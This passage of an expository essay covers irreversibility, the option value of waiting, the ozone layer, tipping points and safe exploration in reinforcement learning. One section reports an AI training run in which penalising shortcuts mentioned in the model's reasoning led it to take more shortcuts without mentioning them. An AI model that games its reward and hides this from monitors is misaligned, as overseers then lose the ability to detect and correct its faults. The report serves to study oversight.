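Irreversibility makes a loss bigger, and it also prevents people from acting on what they learn later. A loss of $1 million a year comes to about $2 million if it lasts two years, and to $25 million in present value if it lasts forever and we discount the future at 4% a year. Courts treat permanence somewhat like this increase in size when they decide on injunctions, since they ask whether a harm is serious as well as irreparable. If permanence only made losses bigger, one could argue that the first principle is unnecessary.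 But the size of the loss does not capture the inability to act on later knowledge, which is the starting point for the economic idea of option value.

### Is every act irreversible?

Sunstein starts with a more basic objection, that every loss is irreversible because time runs in one direction. Nobody can undo an act if we describe it narrowly enough. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can't get the afternoon back, and a five-year delay to an oil project is as final as the drilling would be.

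Every error permanently changes a system's history, but not necessarily its state. If the outcome that matters is the complete record of a bath's temperatures, even a thermostat's smallest error is irreversible. The thermostat can still return the water to 37 °C, though, and from there it can do everything it could do before. For most purposes, a regulator only needs to recover its options, even though the error stays in the record.

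Sunstein gives two answers of his own, which are option value and the fact that some losses are qualitatively distinctive, so that neither money nor a substitute can make up for them. If people value a river for its origins and history, an artificial watercourse of the same shape would not replace it. In such a case people do value the record, so restoring the visible state is not enough.

Sunstein's second answer helps settle what would count as undoing the harm, which a regulator has to know before it can estimate c. It doesn't tell the regulator how much to spend on precaution, because, as Sunstein points out, a thing without substitutes is not infinitely valuable. He notes that people will give up only a limited amount to protect an endangered species or keep a friendship.

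### The value of keeping an option open

Two 1974 papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, worked out the economic answer. Arrow and Fisher imagined an authority that must choose between preserving a virgin redwood forest and opening it to clear-cut logging before it knows what each choice is worth. They argued that waiting for this information is worth some sacrifice.

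Suppose developing a site yields 8 now and later brings either a further gain of 20 or a loss of 30, with equal chances. Leaving the site alone yields 0. After a few years, the owner will learn whether development brings the gain or the loss, even if the site is still undeveloped. An owner who has waited can develop it then, but will have missed the 8. For simplicity, a gain later counts as much as a gain now.

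Develop now: 8 + ½(20) + ½(−30) = 3.

Wait until the truth is known: ½(20) + ½(0) = 10.

Develop now, if undoing it is free: 8 + ½(20) + ½(0) = 18.

If the owner can undo the development at no cost, it is best to develop now and see how it turns out; otherwise, it is best to wait. The gains, losses and probabilities are the same in both cases, so irreversibility alone changes the best choice.

An owner who compared only developing now with never developing would develop, because the first is worth 3 and the second 0. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, analyse a two-period model of this kind and explain how to correct this comparison. Without the prospect of learning, waiting is worth 0, because developing later has an expected value of −5 and the owner would not do it. With that prospect, waiting is worth 10, and the difference of 10 is the quasi-option value. An owner who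 ignores learning can still reach the right decision by subtracting this value from the value of developing now, like a tax on development, which turns 3 into −7.

Quasi-option value is never negative in this model, but an irreversible act can still be the better choice. If the site yielded 16 at once instead of 8, developing now would be worth 11, more than waiting. Fisher and Hanemann trace an earlier critic's mistake to confusing quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative.

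Subtracting the value of waiting from the value of developing now gives

8 − ½(30) = −7.

The gain of 20 doesn't affect the choice, because the owner gets it either way. Even if the good outcome were worth 200, waiting would still be better by 7 (100 against 93). Only the bad outcome matters to the timing. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, calls this the "bad news principle", following the economist Ben Bernanke.

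In this example, whether to develop now depends on the cost of undoing the development. If undoing it costs c, up to 30, then developing now is worth 18 − c/2, which is more than the 10 from waiting as long as c is below 16. At a cost of 20, an owner who had already developed a bad site would pay to undo it, since 20 is less than 30, but an owner who had not yet started should wait.

Waiting is worth less if the information is poor. Suppose the owner will receive a report that is right with probability r, whichever way the truth lies. The owner develops only after a favourable report, which comes half the time, so waiting is worth

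½[20r − 30(1 − r)] = 25r − 15,

or 0 if that is negative. A report that is right 80% of the time makes waiting worth 5. Below 72%, waiting is worth less than the 3 from developing at once, even though the development is irreversible.

### When the only way to learn is to commit

The owner of the site learned the truth just by waiting. If the owner can learn it only by developing the site, waiting is worth 0, because the owner will know no more later than now. Developing at once is worth 3, so it is the better choice.

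Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill to find out whether there is enough to sell. But exploratory wells are only a small part of an oil field. Suppose that developing a fraction f of the site reveals the truth about all of it, and that gains and losses are in proportion to the area. The owner develops the rest only if the news is good, so the plan is worth

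8f + ½(20) − ½(30f) = 10 − 7f.

Developing a tenth of the site is worth 9.3, almost as much as free information. If the whole site must be developed to learn the truth, f is 1 and the plan is worth 3. The right policy therefore depends on how much commitment it takes to learn something. *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature* (2024) studies an investor who can commit to a project in stages, with each commitment affecting the rate of learning. In *Learning from the past in an irreversible investment problem* (2025), each commitment immediately brings extra observations.

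Fisher and Hanemann think dependent learning is uncommon in decisions about preserving nature. The main uncertainty is usually about what development would destroy, and biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants, for example, without cutting the forest down. Their argument is weaker when the question is how a whole system will respond to something new, because studying its parts may not give the answer.

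### Irreversibility on both sides

Waiting keeps options open for the redwood forest but may close them when pollution accumulates, so acting now and learning later may preserve more flexibility in that case. Precautions can be irreversible too. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke cannot get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless. The OECD mentions fishing fleets as a common example of investments that owners cannot convert to other uses.

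Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains that these two kinds of irreversibility bias ordinary cost-benefit analysis in opposite directions. Ignoring the sunk cost of a policy makes the analysis too favourable to adopting it now, while ignoring the permanence of the damage makes it too favourable to delay.

His 2001 paper gives a numerical example. A policy with a one-time cost of $2 billion would stop the emission of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton that remains in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and the discount rate is 4%. In ten years the government will learn whether the damage has fallen to $10 or risen to $30, which are equally likely, and the policy will be worth adopting only at the higher figure. In an ordinary analysis, the policy is worth adopting now because its net benefit is $0.5 billion. The table compares acting now with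 waiting ten years, in billions of dollars.

| Pollutant that decays each year | Later damage per ton | Expected policy cost saved by waiting | Expected damage caused by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 or $30 | 1.33 | 1.24 | Wait |
| 1% | $10 or $30 | 1.33 | 1.49 | Act now |
| 2% | $0 or $40 | 1.33 | 0.82 | Wait |
| 1% | $0 or $40 | 1.33 | 0.99 | Wait |

At 2% a year, half of the pollutant is gone after 35 years, and at 1% after 69 years. The slower decay brings the damage closer to permanent, which is enough to change the decision in the second row. In the last two rows the average damage is the same but the uncertainty is greater, and waiting is better at both rates of decay. The possibility of good news matters here because the government would then regret having spent the $2 billion.

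Pindyck notes that greenhouse gases decay more slowly than this, at closer to 0.5% a year. At that rate, his formula gives a damage from waiting of 1.66 in the less uncertain case, which favours acting now, and 1.10 in the more uncertain case, which still favours waiting.

Economists disagree about whether the environmental or the economic irreversibility is larger in practice. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that in realistic climate models the irreversibility of emissions typically dominates and supports an early carbon tax, though waiting can be best if learning is fast and the climate changes slowly. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, says that the economic irreversibility is often larger, and revisits that result for a case with an avoidable tipping point. Option value theory cannot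 settle the question, because the answer depends on estimates of how long the damage lasts, how much of the cost is sunk and how soon better information will come.

A precaution can also cause the kind of permanent harm it was meant to prevent. Sunstein's examples include a shift from fossil fuels to nuclear power, and an injunction against a logging road, which would stop foresters from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread. He adds that the people who pay to keep an option open may be the people least able to afford it. Flexibility is also not always worth having. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected to misuse his freedom when he heard the Sirens, and a government that expects to give in to lobbying may have good reason to bind itself to a policy.

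### When better information favours caution

Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result, known as the irreversibility effect, is that the prospect of better information makes the more flexible choice more attractive. Whether this effect holds in general is a separate question from whether waiting is best in a given case.

It holds for the site. Let q be the probability that the owner, after receiving any information, will give to the good outcome. Having the site developed from then on is worth 20q − 30(1 − q), or 50q − 30. If this is positive, the owner develops in any case. If it is negative, an owner who developed early must bear the loss, while one who waited avoids it. The advantage of developing now over waiting is therefore

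8 + min(50q − 30, 0).

With no information to come, q stays at ½ and the advantage is 3. With complete information, q becomes either 0, where the advantage is −22, or 1, where it is 8, for an average of −7. Better information spreads out what people will come to believe, and because the advantage is a concave function of q, spreading out the values of q lowers its average. This is an instance of a condition that the economist Larry Epstein published in 1980.

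*Option Value and Flexibility* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) shows that the result holds when the benefits of the two periods are separate and the earlier choice sets an absolute limit on the later one. If a smoothly rising cost of adjustment replaces the absolute limit, better information can favour either choice. Letting the site's owner undo the development at a cost shows how this happens.

| Cost of undoing | Develop now, no information to come | Develop now, truth known later | Value of the information after developing | Value of the information after waiting |
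|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| 10 | 3 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| 16 | 3 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 30 or more | 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 |

If undoing the development costs 4, the information is worth more to an owner who has already developed. Without it, that owner would undo the development to escape an expected loss of 5, and so would sometimes destroy a good project. Suppose the immediate yield were 3 instead of 8. An owner who didn't expect to learn anything would leave the site alone, since developing would be worth −1. An owner who did expect to learn would develop it, since developing would be worth 11 and leaving it alone 10. The effect therefore fails in this case, even though undoing the development is costly.

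*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a similar condition, that the effect holds if the value of information increases with flexibility. It also finds that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

Models of climate policy often lack an absolute limit, because people can respond to bad news by cutting emissions more sharply later. Salanié and Treich confirmed an earlier finding that, with damages and benefits of a common quadratic form, the prospect of learning justifies higher emissions now. With other forms, it has no effect or justifies lower emissions. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found that the effect of learning also depends on attitudes to risk. In one of their cases, expected scientific progress justifies more prevention now only if people's prudence, which leads them to save more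 when the future is riskier, is more than twice their aversion to risk.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the effect holds more widely than this, because conditions such as Gollier and colleagues' are sufficient but not necessary. They also define the effect differently, as occurring when better information moves the first choice closer to the point of greatest flexibility. They consider the real exceptions special and probably unimportant in practice. Seven years later, Salanié and Treich still concluded that "ambiguity is the rule".

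Most of this dispute concerns choices of degree, such as how much to emit or invest, and errors that people can partly correct. The case is simpler when an error would destroy the regulator. Later information is useless to a regulator that has been destroyed, and it cannot make a surviving one worse off, because a survivor can ignore it. The prospect of learning can therefore strengthen the case for avoiding the error but cannot weaken it, provided that the regulator can learn the truth without making the error.

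## Errors that become visible too late

An error doesn't have to be sudden to defeat correction. It can develop over hours or decades and still pass the point of no return before anyone notices. Four moments decide the outcome: when someone makes the error, when an observer could first detect it, when a response takes effect, and the point of no return. The gap between the first two is the detection time, and the gap between the second and third is the response time. Correction works only if

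detection time + response time < time from the error to the point of no return.

An error is latent until an observer can detect it. Suppose the water bath's heater burns out at midnight and the water cools from 37 °C by half a degree an hour. An alarm sounds at 36 °C, and the culture dies at 34 °C. A technician who hears the alarm needs an hour and a half to come in and fit a spare heater. On another night, the heater works, but the culture receives contaminated food at midnight. It has absorbed a lethal dose by four, begins to look sluggish at five, and dies at noon.

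| Error at midnight | First detectable | Response takes effect | Point of no return | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater fails, spare in the laboratory | 02:00 | 03:30 | 06:00 | Survives |
| Heater fails, spare in a shop that opens at nine | 02:00 | 10:00 | 06:00 | Dies |
| Contaminated food, fresh food in the laboratory | 05:00 | 06:30 | 04:00 | Dies |

A spare heater could have saved the second culture, but no response to the third culture's symptoms could have saved it, because they appeared an hour after the point of no return. The culture lived for another seven hours, but the technician could do nothing useful for it. Only earlier detection would have helped, which requires measuring something other than the culture's health, such as the purity of the food. Similarly, a meter on the heater's current would have shown the failure at midnight, two hours before the thermometer did.

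### The ozone layer

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) destroy this ozone, but manufacturers used them for decades in refrigerators, foams, solvents and spray cans because they were stable and seemed harmless. According to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, James Lovelock and colleagues reported in 1973 that nearly all of the two main CFCs ever produced was still in the atmosphere. They wanted to use the gases to trace the movement of air, and wrote that the presence of these gases "constitutes no conceivable hazard". Scientists had accurately measured the cause of the damage, but they could not tell from the measurement alone that it was dangerous.

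The following year the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would happen to the gases. CFCs react with almost nothing in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland used chemistry to predict the loss of ozone before anyone had observed it.

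The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, but other uses continued. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that production at the 1977 rate would eventually reduce global ozone by 5 to 7%, and the public lost interest.

In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third, which theory had not predicted. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020) says the threat turned out "far worse than forecast". The forecasts had left out the effect of clouds over Antarctica. According to NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, these clouds form in very cold air trapped by a ring of winds called the polar vortex, and chlorine and bromine interact with the cloud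 particles in ways that allow rapid destruction of ozone. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its processing software had flagged them as suspect, so the hole went unrecognised for a time.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. It required industrial countries only to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Three years later, when the cause was much clearer, governments agreed to end that consumption.

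The atmosphere responded slowly. Ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000, about 13 years after the treaty, and have since fallen by about a third relative to their level before the hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The UN assessment of 2022 expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic (nearly 80 years after the treaty), 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. That is still the latest full assessment, since the main report of NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is due at the end of the year.

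### What waiting for the damage would have cost

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated the "world avoided", in which nobody regulates ozone-depleting chemicals and they increase by 3% a year. The simulated world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that burns skin has more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers. *Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone* reviews later simulations that also show large shifts in rainfall by the end of the century, with more in the Amazon and India and less in southern Europe and Chile.

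The tropics are the clearest case of a latent error. In the simulation by Newman and colleagues, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere stays constant until about 2053 and then falls to almost nothing by 2058. Ozone-depleting chemicals peaked 15 years after the Antarctic hole was reported. If governments had watched only the tropical lower stratosphere and had reacted just as quickly to its decline, the chemicals would have peaked in about 2068, ten years after the collapse. Detection time depends heavily on where ozone is measured, and measurements through the whole depth of the tropical atmosphere would have given earlier warning. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* estimates that the treaty had already prevented a loss of about 5% there by the early 2010s.

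A rough calculation shows how much a late start delays recovery. Suppose the amount of a chemical in the air grows by 3% a year while emissions continue and falls by 1% a year once they stop, which is about right for a CFC that lasts a century. Each year of growth then takes about three years to undo. If all emissions had stopped in 1987, the amount would have returned to its 1980 level by about 2008. (The real recovery is slower because production ended gradually and old equipment kept leaking.) If emissions had stopped in 2020, when 17% of the world's ozone would have been gone, the amount would have returned to that level in about 2138, 130 years later than if they had stopped in 1987.

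Even the collapse of 2058 would not have been strictly irreversible, because sunlight constantly makes new ozone from oxygen. But on the same assumptions, the chemicals would not have returned to their 1980 level until the late 2200s, too late to help anyone alive at the time of the collapse.

The Montreal Protocol was itself error-driven. Molina and Rowland's warning had led only to partial bans, and the treaty came just after the hole, a large and visible error. But a government that knew only about the hole would not have known what to do, because scientists proposed rival explanations, including solar activity and changes in air movement. A regulator working by trial and error could have banned one suspected cause after another, but even after the right ban, the chemicals took more than a decade to peak, so each trial would have taken at least that long. Molina and Rowland's theory gave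 researchers a possible cause to test as soon as the hole appeared.

The theory was not sufficient either. It identified the right chemicals but greatly underestimated the damage, and a government that trusted its forecast of 5 to 7% could reasonably have decided to wait. The unexpected damage in Antarctica showed that the forecast was too low while the tropical collapse was still decades away. Both the theory and the Antarctic observations were needed, and it helped that the theory came first, because chemists then had 11 years to measure the reactions and the gases before the Antarctic damage was discovered.

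### Watching the repair

The treaty also contained errors, and monitoring has caught them at different speeds. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were higher than reported production could explain. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* found that the extra gas had probably had very little effect up to then. If manufacturers had locked much larger amounts into foam, which leaks the gas slowly, and took ten years to stop, the ozone hole's recovery would be delayed by about two years. Monitoring caught this error quickly compared with the time serious harm would take to build up.

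Another error stayed hidden for longer. The Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, on the assumption that only 0.5% of the amount produced escapes. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that about 3.6% escapes, and that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, although negotiators had expected it to decline (reported in Down To Earth, *Repair delayed*, 2026). Together, the higher escape rate and the growth in use make emissions about 19 times what the negotiators would have expected from the amount used in 2000. The paper estimates that, at current rates, this delays the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11.

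Weather also makes it harder to see whether the repair is working. According to Cassella (2026), in *NASA Confirms*, the 2019 hole had the smallest peak since 1982, and the next year's was among the largest. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA attributes this to an unusually strong polar vortex and still expects recovery later this century. Someone who judged the treaty by a single year could conclude that it had failed or that its work was done. Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, instead looked for the pattern, by month and height, that falling chlorine should produce. This method needs long, detailed records. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing, so the next error would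 take longer to detect.

### How long a system can stay past a threshold

Some systems have a tipping point, a threshold beyond which their present state can no longer sustain itself. Ice sheets and the circulation of the Atlantic Ocean may be examples. In *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021) showed that a system can cross this threshold well before the change becomes irreversible. The system takes time to tip, so it can recover if the pressure on it falls back below the threshold soon enough.

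The simplest model of a tipping point shows how soon that is. Let x be the state of the system and m the pressure on it, measured from the threshold:

dx/dt = m + x².

While m is negative, the system has a resting state at x = −√(−m) and returns there after small disturbances. When m is positive, it has no resting state, and x creeps upwards and then runs away. Suppose m rises past zero to a peak of R and comes down again along a parabola, so that it spends a time T above zero. With time and pressure in the units of this equation, the system recovers only if

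R·T² < 4.

This is an example of an inverse-square law that Ritchie and two other colleagues published in 2019. The duration of an overshoot matters more than its height. An ice sheet that could just survive a peak of 0.2 °C above its threshold during a 100-year overshoot could survive 0.8 °C if the overshoot lasted 50 years, but only 0.05 °C if it lasted 200.

The 2021 study applied this idea to simple models of parts of the climate, with warming that peaks and then settles at 1.5 °C. Slow systems such as ice sheets could stay past their thresholds for a long time without tipping, while fast ones such as monsoons had much less time. The thresholds were chosen for these models, so the results show that safe overshoots are possible, but not how much time any real ice sheet has left. Avoiding tipping also depends on bringing the warming back down, which takes a very long time.

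The slow change that leaves time for recovery also makes the danger hard to see. If m stays at 0.01, the system takes about 31 units of time (π/√m) to pass through the region of the old resting state, and x hardly changes for most of that time. An observer who waits for x to move will therefore see very little just after the threshold, when a response would do the most good.

### Early-warning signals

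Since the state itself gives so little warning, researchers look at how the system fluctuates. Near a tipping point it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which they call critical slowing down. If it recovers at a rate λ, the correlation between readings taken a time Δt apart is

e^(−λΔt),

and for random disturbances of constant strength the variance is proportional to 1/λ. As λ approaches zero, successive readings become more alike and the fluctuations become larger. These are the two most common early-warning signals. Neither measures the distance to the threshold directly, and both can rise for other reasons, such as disturbances that themselves become larger or more persistent.

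In the model above, λ is 2√(−m). Suppose m starts at −0.25, so that λ is 1 per year and the correlation between yearly readings is 0.37. When the system is halfway to the threshold, the correlation has risen only to 0.49. An observer could easily miss this change, because a correlation estimated from fifty yearly readings has a standard error of about 0.13. After 99% of the distance, the correlation is 0.90. That rise is easy to detect, but by then there may be no time to respond.

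The signals have worked under controlled conditions. Dai and colleagues (2012) grew many populations of yeast in the laboratory, diluted them every day, and found larger and slower fluctuations as the populations approached collapse. The signals have done much worse on field data. O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the methods on plankton records from lakes around the world. Most indicators did no better than chance, and few of the abrupt changes were transitions of the kind the theory describes. The signals might do better on true tipping points, but a lake manager doesn't know in advance which kind of change is coming.

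Predicting when a system will tip is harder still. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) extrapolated signals in sea-surface temperatures and estimated that the Atlantic circulation would collapse around the middle of this century. Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*, varied the data and assumptions behind such estimates and got dates from 2050 to 8065. A rising signal is a good reason to investigate a system more closely, but the lack of one is poor evidence of safety, especially since a large enough shock can push a system out of its resting state without any slowing down beforehand.

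### A correction that hid the error

In all these cases the system's own behaviour delayed detection. A regulator can also delay detection by correcting the signal along with the fault. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe how this happened while Google was training an AI model. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour, such as taking a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the task as intended. In this training run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

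With the penalty, the shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model had learned, at least in part, to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working well.

This resembles Ashby's argument that a successful error-controlled regulator blocks its own source of information, except that here information about the error declined faster than the error itself. The model's reasoning no longer mentioned some shortcuts, so detecting them required checking what the model had done. Google gives the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This policy keeps the reasoning more useful as a sensor but leaves some visible faults there uncorrected.

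## Whether a learner can avoid fatal mistakes it has never made

Detecting errors faster doesn't help against an error that kills at once. Suppose someone has to open one of two doors. One is safe and the other is fatal, and nothing the person can observe beforehand depends on which is which. The chance p of opening the left door is then the same whichever door is fatal. The person dies with probability p if the left door is fatal and 1 − p if the right door is. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one of the two cases the chance of death is a half or more.

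This holds for any way of choosing, from a coin toss to a long calculation. The odds need not be even, since a person who always goes left is safe if the right-hand door is the fatal one, but no method is safe in both worlds. With ten unrelated pairs of doors in a row, there are 1,024 possible worlds, and for any method there is at least one in which the chance of getting through is 1 in 1,024 or less.

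*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes this argument about reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from rewards how to act. In one environment, the first action earns a reward of 1 every round, and the second leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In another environment, the two actions are swapped. Learning theorists measure performance by regret, which is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner that always starts with the same action has a regret of about 1,000 in one of the environments. A learner that chooses its first action at random has an expected regret of about 500 in each.

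### Guarantees that rest on trying everything

Under most guarantees in learning theory, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The algorithms achieve this by trying every action often enough to learn its effects, which works only if later success can make up for any mistake.

Theorists avoid the problem of fatal mistakes through various assumptions. Some assume ergodicity, meaning that the learner can get from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes this informally as a world where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", and points out that most physical systems would break before then. Others restart the learner after each episode, as a simulator can. Still others compare the learner only with the best that anyone could do from its present position.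 By that standard, a learner in a trap has no further regret, because every action there is equally useless. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed to do well across a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they come across.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, considered a learner whose performance approaches the best available from its current position in every environment that a computer could simulate. They proved that, with probability 1, such a learner ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer destroy itself. If it ever stopped trying an action, it would do badly in an environment where one more try led to the highest possible reward for ever. Its experience can never rule that environment out, so it has to keep trying everything, including dangerous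 actions. If a course of action has a 1% chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving a thousand attempts is about 0.00004.

The proof assumes that the real environment offers no way to earn nearly maximal reward forever, but the result holds for existing algorithms of this type even without that assumption. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out, but he never tested it.

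### Staying within reach of home

A learner can avoid traps by exploring only where it knows it can return. Moldovan and Abbeel compare this to a skier avoiding a slope that leads into a valley with no lift back up. Their learner begins with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the ways the environment might work. A plan is safe at level δ if, whenever someone recalls the learner, it could return home with probability at least δ.

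A learner can fail to get back even when a route exists. It may know that one of two roads leads back without knowing which, and then it has to guess. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return plan that is likely enough to work, given all the environments the learner thinks possible. They also show that an unsafe plan can look safe when it is judged by the average of those environments.

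*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves how much time a planner can lose through such averaging. Suppose a crossing takes 20 steps, a detour takes 24, and a run lasts 100. In one environment the crossing is safe. In another it traps the learner 10% of the time, so the expected time is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100, or 28 steps. A planner whose model gives the same average prediction in both environments will choose the same route in both, so in one of them its expected time will be four steps longer than the better route's. The paper also describes a planner that, under certain conditions, matches the better route's expected time in both. Unlike at the doors, a better model could distinguish these environments.

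Checking whether a safe plan exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter test that is quick to apply but rejects some safe plans. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) starts from a few states the learner knows are safe and works outwards. A rover without a map, for example, can estimate the slope ahead from ground it has already measured, and drive on only if the ground ahead is safe and the rover can get back.

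Both methods require the learner to learn about a place before going there, which is possible only if places are related in ways the learner can use. The rover would fail at a cliff edge hidden in flat ground for the same reason that the homeostat failed with Ashby's spring.

### Caution under a prior

A learner with a prior can also decide that a trial is not worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a choice between a sure reward of 0.5 a round and an action that may start yielding 1 a round at some unknown time, or may never do so. The learner initially gives "never" a 50% chance and values each round at 90% of the one before. On the first round, trying the action is worth 0.59, more than the sure reward's 0.5. If the learner tries it on round 100 and gets nothing, another try is worth at most 0.46, so it stops trying.

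It gives up any guarantee of finding the best action when it stops. Its safety also depends on the prior. Someone who is wrongly 90% sure that the left door is the fatal one will open the right door and die.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a more cautious learner. It lists the most probable environments until their probabilities add up to, say, 95%, then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across that list. At the two doors with even odds, both environments are on the list and each door is fatal in one of them, so the learner hands the choice to a mentor, which may be a person or a policy its designers trust. If the learner were 97% sure that the left door was fatal, only that environment would be on the list, and it would open the right door.

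"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that a sufficiently pessimistic learner will probably never cause an event of a given kind for the first time, even if its designers cannot specify the events they fear. The learner can defer to a mentor, but does so less and less often, and comes to perform at least as well as the mentor. The proof assumes that the learner's prior includes the true environment, and the learner's calculations are intractable in general.

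### Asking someone who knows

Cohen, Catt and Hutter's algorithm, Mentee, leaves all its exploration to a mentor, and is more likely to hand over a move when it expects to learn a lot. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid in which each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Algorithms that explored for themselves fell into the traps. Mentee handed over about 7% of its moves and earned more reward than those algorithms or the mentor. It can still destroy itself if it makes a bad prediction while acting alone.

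Kosoy proved a limit on how many questions a learner needs to ask an advisor. The proof assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The learner acts without asking only if, under every hypothesis it has not discarded, the advisor might take the same action. If the learner plans 16 times further ahead, the bound on the number of questions doubles and the bound on total regret grows eightfold, so the bound on average regret halves. The proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses.

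A real learner rarely meets the same situation twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore allows infinitely many situations. In each of T rounds, the learner observes a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has a probability of avoiding catastrophe that the learner never observes, and the learner's chance of surviving all T rounds is the product of these probabilities. A learner that is 99.9% safe in every round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, so a small average risk is not enough. Regret is the mentor's chance of surviving all T rounds minus the learner's. Both regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks must approach zero as T grows.

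The proof relies on an assumption that they call local generalization. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the learner takes action a in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. Then for any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations and L is a constant. In words, borrowing the mentor's answer from a similar situation adds little risk. If the mentor has shown how long to heat the water bath for a flask at 4 °C, the same answer is nearly right at 4.1 °C.

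The kilogram of ice at 0 °C breaks this assumption if temperature is the only measure of distance, because it is only four degrees colder but needs three and a half times as much heat. The proof requires only that the assumption hold under some description of the situations, such as one that puts ice far from water. The learner does not need to know this description, but it must be able to tell how far a new situation is from the ones it has asked about. To do that, it must already know something about which differences matter.

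Their algorithm combines two safeguards. First, an ordinary learning method, trained on the mentor's answers, proposes an action in each round, which keeps wrong actions rare. Second, the learner asks for help instead of acting if the situation is further than a threshold ε from every earlier one where the mentor, when asked, gave the proposed action as the answer. Each wrong action can then add at most L·ε to the risk, so M wrong actions can add at most L·ε·M.

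*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to a wide range of learning algorithms. If a single number describes each situation and there are 100 million rounds, the paper's settings give a threshold of 1/10,000, about a million questions and about 100 wrong actions, which would add about 1% to the risk if L is 1. These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors, which can be large.

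If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, then apart from those factors the added risk and the share of rounds with a question both shrink in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n+2)).

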